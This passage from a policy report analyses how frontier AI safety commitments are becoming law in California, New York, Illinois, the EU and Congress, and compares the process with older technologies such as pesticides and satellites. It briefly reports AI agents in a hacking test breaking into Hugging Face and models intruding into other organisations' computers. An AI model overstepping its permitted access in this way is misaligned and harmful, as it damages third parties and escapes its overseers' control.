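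Keeping one document has its own risks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, critics can now accuse a company of breaking the law as well as its own commitments, but the dispute also shows how a company can benefit from vague wording in its own framework.

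### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and will face fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the companies. CSIS notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable rules, and that legislators removed its requirement for outside audits after fierce opposition.

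Illinois went further with SB 315, approved in 2026, which makes independent audits compulsory. This exception to CSIS's pattern is useful to watch because the September 2026 White House accord also includes a promise of outside audits, but without legal force. A Michigan bill would create a similar duty, but it was far from passing in mid-2026.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets broadly worded duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but doesn't require them to publish a safety framework. Every developer must document how it built the model, summarise the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

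The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. According to CSIS, the American laws focus on mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, while the EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

Companies agree to write a framework when they sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. They also agree to give the framework to the Commission's AI Office and to report on each model before putting it on the market. For the riskiest models, they agree to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a company has searched and can't find qualified ones. Signing the code, like following the EU's toy standards, is one way to show compliance with the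 law. The code serves this purpose until official technical standards replace it.

The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. About two dozen companies signed by the start of August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but its models remain subject to the Act.

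The duties carried no penalties for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. Models that were on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

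The better-known delay concerns the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose changing the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
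| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The company | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Approved | Mostly the company | Compulsory audit |
| EU AI Act and its code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | The company first, then the Commission if it disagrees | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
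| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Bill | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements | Compulsory audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies |

### Washington against the state laws

Republican leaders and the Trump administration have spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on writing a federal one. In 2025 they tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI legislation to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, which Public Citizen, a consumer group, called a major victory over the AI industry. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal funding. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reports that House members criticised officials over the policy in January 2026.

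An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. That generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt the state laws. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

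The best argument for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state, and a company that had to follow fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would spend money on paperwork that makes nobody safer. The three state laws are still similar enough that this cost is probably modest. The argument would be stronger if states began to require conflicting tests.

### The June restrictions on model releases

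The same administration also imposed the most forceful restriction on a frontier model so far. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered requiring government review before release. The order Trump signed on 1 June made the review voluntary.

Eleven days later the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. Export control law lets officials restrict a sensitive technology without new legislation, and it can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. A company that sells to the public can't easily check each user's citizenship, which helps explain why ARI described the directive as effectively a limit on deployment.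 The directive didn't stop the product line for long, and Anthropic announced newer versions of both models that November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of published rules. In a letter, five Democratic senators asked how officials decide that a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By then the administration had finished the framework for its voluntary reviews but had not disclosed its contents. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public or most of Congress did.

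### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), would go well beyond the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of what a framework must cover closely follow California's. But a Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so companies could no longer satisfy the law with whatever they chose to promise.

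The bill defines a large developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. This would cover a start-up that has raised billions but sells little, which California's revenue test leaves out. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor couldn't have a financial stake in the company or be paid based on the result.

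The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. Its job would be to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The process would run like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
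2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has a week to give its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An emergency order would have to explain the danger and state the conditions for lifting it, unlike the June directive, whose standards the senators were still asking about in August. Penalties would run to $1 million a day for each violation, so a three-month violation could cost about $90 million.

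Unlike the auditors in the White House accord, these verifiers would judge the safeguards themselves and report to the government. The bill's safety standard has a weakness, though, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could use the large benefits of a very popular model to justify a risk that would be unacceptable in an industry with a fixed limit. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, although they could lose their licences.

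The FRONTIER Act has not become law. ARI's point that few qualified independent verifiers exist applies to it too. The bill's drafters seem to have expected this problem, because the bill would have the government's auditors report on the market for verifiers every year.

### One objection in the Senate

Senators were working on their own version in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. That week, a coalition asked senators for binding standards but warned against trading "strong state laws in exchange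 for weaker federal standards", in a letter published by ARI (2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate proposal by some senators for disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

By the end of the month, the main talks, between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

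On 29 September, the day the executives signed the accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would require developers to give a new AI Safety Board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. The voluntary federal scheme allows access up to 30 days before release. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. A bill that Warner's office (2026) promoted in July, before most of the summer's hacking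 incidents became public, left incident reports voluntary.

Cruz said the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that any federal law must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection doesn't show what most senators thought, because a contested bill almost never passes by unanimous consent and senators often ask for it to put the other side on record. But Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill, so his opposition carried more weight than a single vote. Opinion didn't split neatly by party, as the Republican Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing the same day.

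The accord may have made inaction easier. Asked outside the White House about regulation, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, did not commit to any legislation and pointed to the companies' "statement of principles". He and Trump had favoured a light approach long before the accord, so it was probably more a convenient justification than the cause.

### Older laws

While Congress argued, enforcers used laws that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands,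 according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

These inquiries may never lead to a case. But frontier developers have published many safety promises, so in a deception case the FTC's lawyers would have specific statements to compare with the companies' conduct. They could also use documents that companies have kept separate from their legal compliance.

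California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

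Negligence claims traditionally allege foreseeable harm from too little care. If the court accepts that argument, the case could matter more than SB 53's penalties, because the size of a negligence claim depends on the harm done rather than a fixed cap. The case could also lead a court to define reasonable care for a frontier developer, which legislators have so far left mostly to the companies. A judgment could take years, though, and the case may settle before then.

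### Agreements between governments

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding treaty that deals specifically with AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. A year later, no one had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

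The convention would do little about frontier models even if every signatory ratified it. It requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly when public authorities or their contractors use it. Each state can choose how to deal with the risks from other private companies' AI. National security and most research on systems not yet in use are exempt. These gaps helped to attract signatures from governments that disagree about regulating companies. The gaps also leave the convention with a score on obligation and precision close to that of the 1985 ozone convention, which became demanding only when members added detailed rules.

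The UN's work on AI has produced advice and meetings but no binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. On 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding, and he has no power to start treaty negotiations himself.

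The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have held separate talks with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

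The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had publicly made a narrower agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Voice of America's report on the Shenzhen talks, none of the written statements released afterwards include the broader agreement. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording, and their officials may understand the commitment differently.

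## What the earlier cases predict for frontier AI

By early December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws on frontier AI, but no treaty limited what companies could build. Several older technologies ended up with a similar split between binding national rules and voluntary international ones. Comparing these cases helps separate what makes voluntary rules binding from what happened at the same time.

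The table covers nineteen episodes and seven possible causes. Market power is high if the people who wanted a binding rule controlled the activity or could deny others something they needed, such as customers, licences or grants. A rule is checkable if an outsider can tell whether people are following it, on terms that those inspected will accept. A legal hook is an existing law, treaty, licence or grant that the new rule could attach to. The column on the American position applies only to rules between countries.

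| Episode | Result | Who wanted a binding rule (market power) | Decision rule | Checkable | US position | Disaster | Legal hook | Firms wanted rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space principles, 1963–67 | Hardened | Both superpowers (high) | Consensus | Partly | For | None | No | No |
| Chemical weapons, to 1993 | Hardened | Western governments (high) | Consensus | Yes | For | Gas attacks, 1980s | No | Partly |
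| Pesticide consent, 1985–98 | Hardened | Importing countries, then the European Community (high) | Consensus | Yes | Signed only | Bhopal, 1984 | European regulation | Yes |
| Mercury, 2005–13 | Hardened | European Union (high) | Consensus | Yes | For, from 2009 | Minamata, 1950s | Export bans | Yes |
| Biosafety protocol, 1995–2000 | Hardened | Developing countries, EU (high) | Consensus | Yes | Against | None | Parent convention | No |
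| Cybercrime, 2019–24 | Hardened | Russia and allies (low) | Majority vote to begin | Partly | Against, then took part | None | National criminal laws | No |
| Space treaties to guidelines, after 1979 | Softened | Developing countries (low) | Consensus | Partly | Against | None | 1967 treaty | No |
| Telephone treaty, after 1988 | Softened | Russia, Arab and African states (low) | Votes in Dubai | Partly | Against | None | 1988 treaty | No |
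| State cyberattacks, since 2011 | Stayed voluntary | Russia, China (low) | Consensus | No | Against | Ukraine power cut, 2015 | No | No |
| Biological inspections, 1995–2001 | Failed | Most members (low) | Consensus | No | Against | Anthrax leak, 1979 | 1972 treaty | No |
| Chemicals in general, 2006–23 | Stayed voluntary | Some governments (low) | Consensus | No | Against | None | No | No |
| US plant disclosure, 1985–86 | Hardened | Congress (high) | Majority | Yes | – | Bhopal, 1984 | No | No |
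| US plant security, 2002–07 | Hardened | Congress, then industry (high) | Majority | Yes | – | 11 September 2001 | No | Yes |
| US plant security, 2023 | Softened | House, industry (high) | One senator could block | Yes | – | None | Expired | Yes |
| US genetic engineering, 1975–78 | Bound grant recipients | NIH (high over grantees) | Agency decision | Partly | – | None | Research grants | No |
| European genetic engineering, 1982–90 | Hardened | European Commission (high) | Vote of governments | Partly | – | None | No | No |
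| US DNA screening, 2009–26 | Bound grant recipients | White House (high over grantees) | Executive order | Yes | – | None | Research grants | Yes |
| US satellite disposal, 2002–22 | Hardened | FCC (high) | Majority of commissioners | Yes | – | Satellite collision, 2009 | Licences | Unclear |
| EU disinformation code, 2018–25 | Hardened | European Commission (high) | Commission decision | Partly | – | None | Digital Services Act | No |

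### Which causes matter

Market power has predicted past outcomes best. In ten of the eleven episodes where rules hardened, supporters of a binding rule had substantial market power. The exception is the UN cybercrime convention, for which Russia had votes in the General Assembly but little market power, and that treaty has not yet taken effect. Among the six episodes where rules softened or never hardened, supporters of a binding rule had substantial market power only in the 2023 lapse of the plant security rules, when one senator's objection was enough to defeat them.

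The American position matters nearly as much for international rules. The United States opposed a binding rule in all five international episodes that did not produce one. It also opposed the biosafety protocol and voted against starting the cybercrime talks, so other states can write a treaty over its objections. But the United States doesn't have to regulate its own companies under a treaty it hasn't joined.

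Checkability looks more like a minimum requirement for a voluntary rule to become binding than the cause. None of the three uncheckable rules became binding, and the checkable limit on satellite disposal took twenty years to become a binding American rule. However, states do sometimes sign a ban that nobody can check, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Negotiators worked by consensus in five of the six international cases that ended in binding law and four of the five that didn't, so the consensus rule, which people often blame for the lack of treaties, doesn't explain the difference. Requiring unanimity does more damage later, when members want to add a chemical to a list or legislators need to renew an expiring law.

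How much a legal hook helps depends on what kind it is. Three of the five international failures had an existing treaty to build on, and it didn't help. Where voluntary rules did become binding, the hooks were mostly domestic laws, such as the European pesticide regulation of 1992 and the American and European bans on exporting mercury.

Within countries, regulators seem not to need a disaster to make a voluntary code binding if they already have a legal or funding power to attach it to. Those who controlled grants, licences or a law on online platforms attached codes to them without waiting for mass deaths. In the two American cases where rules became binding without such a power, Congress acted only after thousands of people had died. Europe adopted its 1990 directives on genetic engineering without an existing power or a disaster, because the Commission wanted to stop twelve countries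 from each writing its own rules. American AI companies have a similar worry about each state writing its own.

In five episodes, firms wanted their rivals bound. Three produced binding rules for everyone concerned, one bound grant recipients, and the other was the accidental lapse of 2023. Industry support therefore helps a great deal, but most of the rules became binding without it.

### Do disasters make law?

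*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists industries where serious incidents forced governments to impose outside oversight. The United States, for example, began requiring approval before a medicine could be sold only after a sulfanilamide remedy killed over 100 people in 1937. But in the cross-case table, a disaster preceded six of the eleven hardenings and two of the six failures, a difference too small to rely on.

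Bhopal gives the disaster explanation its best support, but the record is mixed. The leak created pressure to act, and what was done depended on the balance of power in each forum. Congress passed the right-to-know act 22 months later, but only after a second leak in West Virginia, and the act required disclosure rather than lower emissions. The FAO adopted its pesticide code the year after Bhopal without a consent clause, because exporting governments still objected to one. Bhopal also prompted the voluntary Responsible Care program.

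In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit a working American one, Iridium 33, nearly 800 km above Siberia. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites and left about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. The American military began warning more operators about close approaches, and COPUOS started the work that led to its voluntary guidelines of 2019, but no binding international rule followed.

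The collision also exposed a flaw in the existing 25-year limit. The Cosmos satellite had stopped working in about 1995, so the limit would have let it stay in orbit until 2020. The FCC took thirteen more years to shorten the limit, and by then companies were launching thousands of satellites.

Sixteen months after the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health attached binding conditions to its grants, though no disaster had occurred. But the lack of an accident probably helped Congress lose interest in a law for everyone else.

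*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster) would slow the AI race. In its model, each developer compares what it expects from leading the race with what it expects from following. A catastrophe would hurt leader and follower alike, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. An accident may convince everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but it doesn't change which choice is better. If a developer thinks it would build the technology more safely than its rival, the accident gives it a reason to hurry. In the model, an accident slows the race only if it is bad enough for governments to change developers' incentives, for example by making the developer liable.

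The cancellation depends on the harm falling equally on both sides. That may hold for human extinction but not for most accidents, since a company whose model kills people can lose customers and lawsuits while its rival carries on. Still, events in the summer of 2026 fit the paper's expectation fairly well. After AI models broke into other organisations' computers, six companies signed a voluntary accord and officials turned to existing laws, but Congress passed no law in response. Nobody died in those incidents, so they are weak evidence about what would follow an AI disaster on Bhopal's scale.

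### How fast rules move and how fast AI does

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The table shows how many times the time horizon would double, at that rate, in the time each of four codes took to become binding.

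| Movement | Time taken | Doublings in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar to grant conditions | 16 months | 4 |
| White House AI commitments to California's SB 53 | 26 months | 7 |
| EU disinformation code to legal recognition | 7 years | 23 |
| Pesticide code to treaty text | 13 years | 43 |

If the trend held for another 26 months, about seven more doublings would multiply the time horizon by roughly 150, from 27 hours to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Legislators who moved as fast as California did would be writing rules for models that can do projects lasting years, after experience only with models that can do a few days' work. Over 13 years, the same growth rate would multiply the time horizon by about ten trillion, which mostly shows that the trend shouldn't be extrapolated that far.

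METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons' length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That shift equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

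A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. If the trend were right and only the level wrong, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that ability on real work is growing more slowly than forecast.

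METR's newer tests gave similar results on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The newest models had still improved on such tasks from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

The pace could also rise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

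The comparison with pesticides makes AI law look quicker than it is, because it compares a state statute with a treaty. The pesticide consent procedure began in 1989, and the European Community made it binding on its exporters in 1992, three years later, which is not much longer than the 26 months to SB 53.

Pesticides hardly changed while officials were learning from the voluntary scheme, an advantage that AI rules lack. For example, a dinoseb shipment in 1998 posed the same danger as one in 1989.

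### Where frontier AI stands

The next table scores frontier AI on the same causes, separately for the two levels.

| Cause | National and EU law | Agreements between states |
|---|---|---|
| Market power of those who want binding rules | High: the EU and California can fine companies that want their customers | Low: the UN secretary-general and smaller states control few chips or models |
| Decision rule | Majority in state legislatures; usually 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate | Consensus in many UN bodies, majority in the General Assembly |
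| Checkable | Partly: outsiders can see reports and audits more easily than safety itself | Partly: large data centres are visible, software isn't |
| Leading state's position | The White House prefers one light federal law to state laws | The United States has backed talks, but no binding limits |
| Disaster | Break-ins by models, no deaths | None |
| Legal hook | Many, including the AI Act, export controls, consumer law and negligence | Little: the one AI treaty is not in force |
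| Firms want rivals bound | Some do | Little sign of it |

Frontier AI could score high or low on checkability. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In AI, as in the drug industry, the best evidence of danger may be a trade secret. If reviewers accept that arrangement, the public has to take their conclusions largely on trust.

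*Beyond Training* (2026) assesses ways of governing models while they run for users, and rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios. It finds three measures unworkable under self-regulation alone, because a company's statement about its own systems means little until a trusted outsider certifies it. Self-regulation does best on keeping models' written reasoning readable so that monitors can follow it.

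AI scores highest on legal hooks. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued that no institution could make a frontier developer change, delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under export control law, and in August the European Commission gained the power to order a model off the market.

Companies' motives are mixed. Anthropic backed SB 53, while Meta refused to sign the EU's code. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why firms might want rules on one another. An accident at one company, like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, could destroy public trust in the whole industry, yet each firm would rather let the others pay for prevention. The paper suggests compulsory insurance, with the insurer policing every firm. It describes the Frontier Model Forum, the developers'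 own safety body, as still far from resembling the nuclear operators' institute.

### Predictions for national and EU law

These scores suggest that only some voluntary promises will become binding. Legislators will probably keep writing into law the ones that an outsider can check, such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents and hiring an auditor. At least one more jurisdiction will probably follow Illinois in making outside audits compulsory by the end of 2028. If none has by then, or if Illinois has dropped its own requirement, this prediction is wrong.

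The promise to stop is different, because nobody agrees on how to measure the point at which a company should stop. Without a deadly disaster, legislators will probably not set a fixed level of danger above which a company must halt. A statute that set such a level without a disaster would count against this prediction, but a law that let an official suspend a model at her discretion would not.

When legal duties approach, companies are likely to promise less in the documents that regulators can enforce, as the platforms did with the disinformation code. One test is to compare the frameworks that large developers file under SB 53 at the start and end of 2027. The prediction is wrong if the commitments have become more specific and less qualified.

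The earlier cases suggest that the US government will use its existing powers to bind AI companies before Congress lets a regulator block unsafe models. Conditions on federal purchases are a likely next step, since they work much like the conditions on research grants. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to enforce security standards on AI developers. They rated a scheme limited to companies that sell to the government "medium" on security, compliance and the burden on industry. They rated a mandatory standard high on security and compliance, but it put the largest burden on industry. The draft that Stan described in September would let officials block models. If Congress passes a similar law by the end of 2028 without a deadly disaster first, the earlier cases will have been a poor guide.

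Any federal law will have to settle whether it overrides state laws, the question that divided supporters of the 1977 bills on genetic engineering. This prediction will be wrong if Congress passes a frontier AI law that ignores preemption. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that June's bipartisan draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Companies would give up little in return for preemption under that draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the November 2026 midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. If a federal law overrides the state laws and puts weaker duties in their place, a new statute will have softened the American regime.

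If an AI disaster killed many people in the United States, Congress would probably pass a law within about two years, mostly on disclosure and emergency planning, as it did after Bhopal. Two years without a law, or an immediate limit on how capable models may be, would count against this prediction.

### Predictions for agreements between states

As long as the United States opposes binding limits, governments will probably produce principles, dialogues and channels for reporting incidents. The secretary-general's call for a global framework by November 2027 should therefore lead to a voluntary text at most. A binding text with American support by then would be strong evidence against this comparison with earlier cases.

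The mercury case suggests how a binding treaty on frontier AI could come about, since the United States accepted a mercury treaty that required little beyond its existing law. If the United States and China both required domestic developers to report large training runs, a treaty on such reports would become much more likely. If both countries had such laws for five years and no treaty negotiations began, that would be evidence against this prediction.

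Other governments could also adopt a treaty without the United States, as they did with the biosafety protocol. Their treaty would probably govern the sale and use of AI in their own countries and take effect mostly through their national laws. This prediction would be wrong if American developers changed how they train models to satisfy a treaty their government had refused.

The cross-case table omits how dangerous governments believe the technology is, which may be an important gap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted costly, intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. A similar belief about AI could outweigh several low scores in the table.

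Even then, timing would be a problem. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. After a decade of preparation, the pesticide treaty took two years to negotiate, more than three times as long as that lead. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would not know who would be ahead when it took effect. Finke recommends letting states withdraw on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement.

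### Three rival forecasts

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes voluntary codes as a normal stage before law. Companies write their own policies, governments and industry agree on shared goals, the practices that work become standard, and legislators make them binding if too few firms comply. Loke's review of six cases of self-governance supports the last step. For example, American physicists held back papers on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, and Congress put secrecy into law in 1946.

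Wildeford's main example, aviation, fits his argument less well than he suggests. Congress made some certification compulsory in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, when commercial flying was young. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, industry leaders championed the act because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. Airlines developed voluntary practices over the following decades, but under that binding law. Wildeford himself doubts that AI companies will have decades to develop such practices, and worries that competition will make them abandon their promises first.

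The opposite forecast is that voluntary codes will hold off binding law. Companies may intend this, as they do in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, but it could also happen without their intent. Thierer (2022) argued in *Governing Emerging Technology* that fast innovation, slow legislatures and a divided society make traditional regulation "difficult and, frankly, unlikely", which leaves soft law as the second-best option. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, calls soft law possibly the worst form of governance except for all the others.

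Thierer has been right about Congress so far but wrong about other legislatures. California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have rules on frontier AI, and METR publishes a reference on them for laboratory staff. The House speaker used the White House accord to avoid committing to a bill. This looks like forestalling, but it may only have delayed a law that Congress was already struggling to write.

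National law without a treaty fits the older cases best. Seven of the eight national and European episodes ended with a binding rule for at least some people, compared with six of the eleven international ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soft law* (2017) similarly argues that treaties demand too many resources to be effective for most technologies.

The three forecasts can all be right about different promises. If Congress writes the accord's audits into law, the voluntary code will have been a stage toward binding law. If members keep citing the accord as a reason to wait while the companies miss its deadlines, it will be more accurate to say that the code forestalled legislation.

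### How far to trust the comparison

Each of the nineteen episodes is in the table because a rule moved or somebody tried hard to move it, so codes that nobody tried to change are missing. The table can help identify what distinguishes successful attempts, but it can't give the odds that a particular code will become binding.

The episodes also influenced one another. Bhopal appears twice, seven rows concern chemicals, and many of the same governments took part in most of the talks. The nineteen rows therefore provide fewer than nineteen independent tests, which makes it hard to separate the effects of seven causes.

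Scoring takes judgement, and knowing how each episode ended makes it easy to conclude that the winners were powerful. For example, the European governments that wanted biological inspections had large markets for medicines. Their side has a low score in the table because they never threatened to close those markets, but another scorer might give it a high one. Market power would then be present in two of the six episodes that didn't harden, instead of one. It would still be the best predictor, but by a smaller margin.

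Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology more than with any case in the table. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. According to these works, AI differs from nuclear technology in that it is mostly software, changes faster, is led by private companies, and has prompted nothing like the world's shared reaction to Hiroshima. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once somebody publishes a model's weights, controls on chips may no longer keep the model from spreading. Some of the works also warn that nobody can rerun history with one cause removed.

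Hatz argues that an imperfect analogy can still show what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China would probably object to an AI treaty that froze today's rankings for the same reason, just as countries without launchers objected to letting the first arrivals keep the Moon's resources.

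The worst AI risks also differ in kind from anything in the table. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Every disaster that resulted in a binding rule in these cases left survivors and a working government to write it, but a loss of control over AI might not.

Frontier AI is easier to govern than the earlier cases in one respect, because only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. Loke found that self-governance was more likely in small fields, where each firm has few rivals to persuade. Regulators also have fewer firms to watch. This advantage will shrink if training gets cheaper or good models spread freely.
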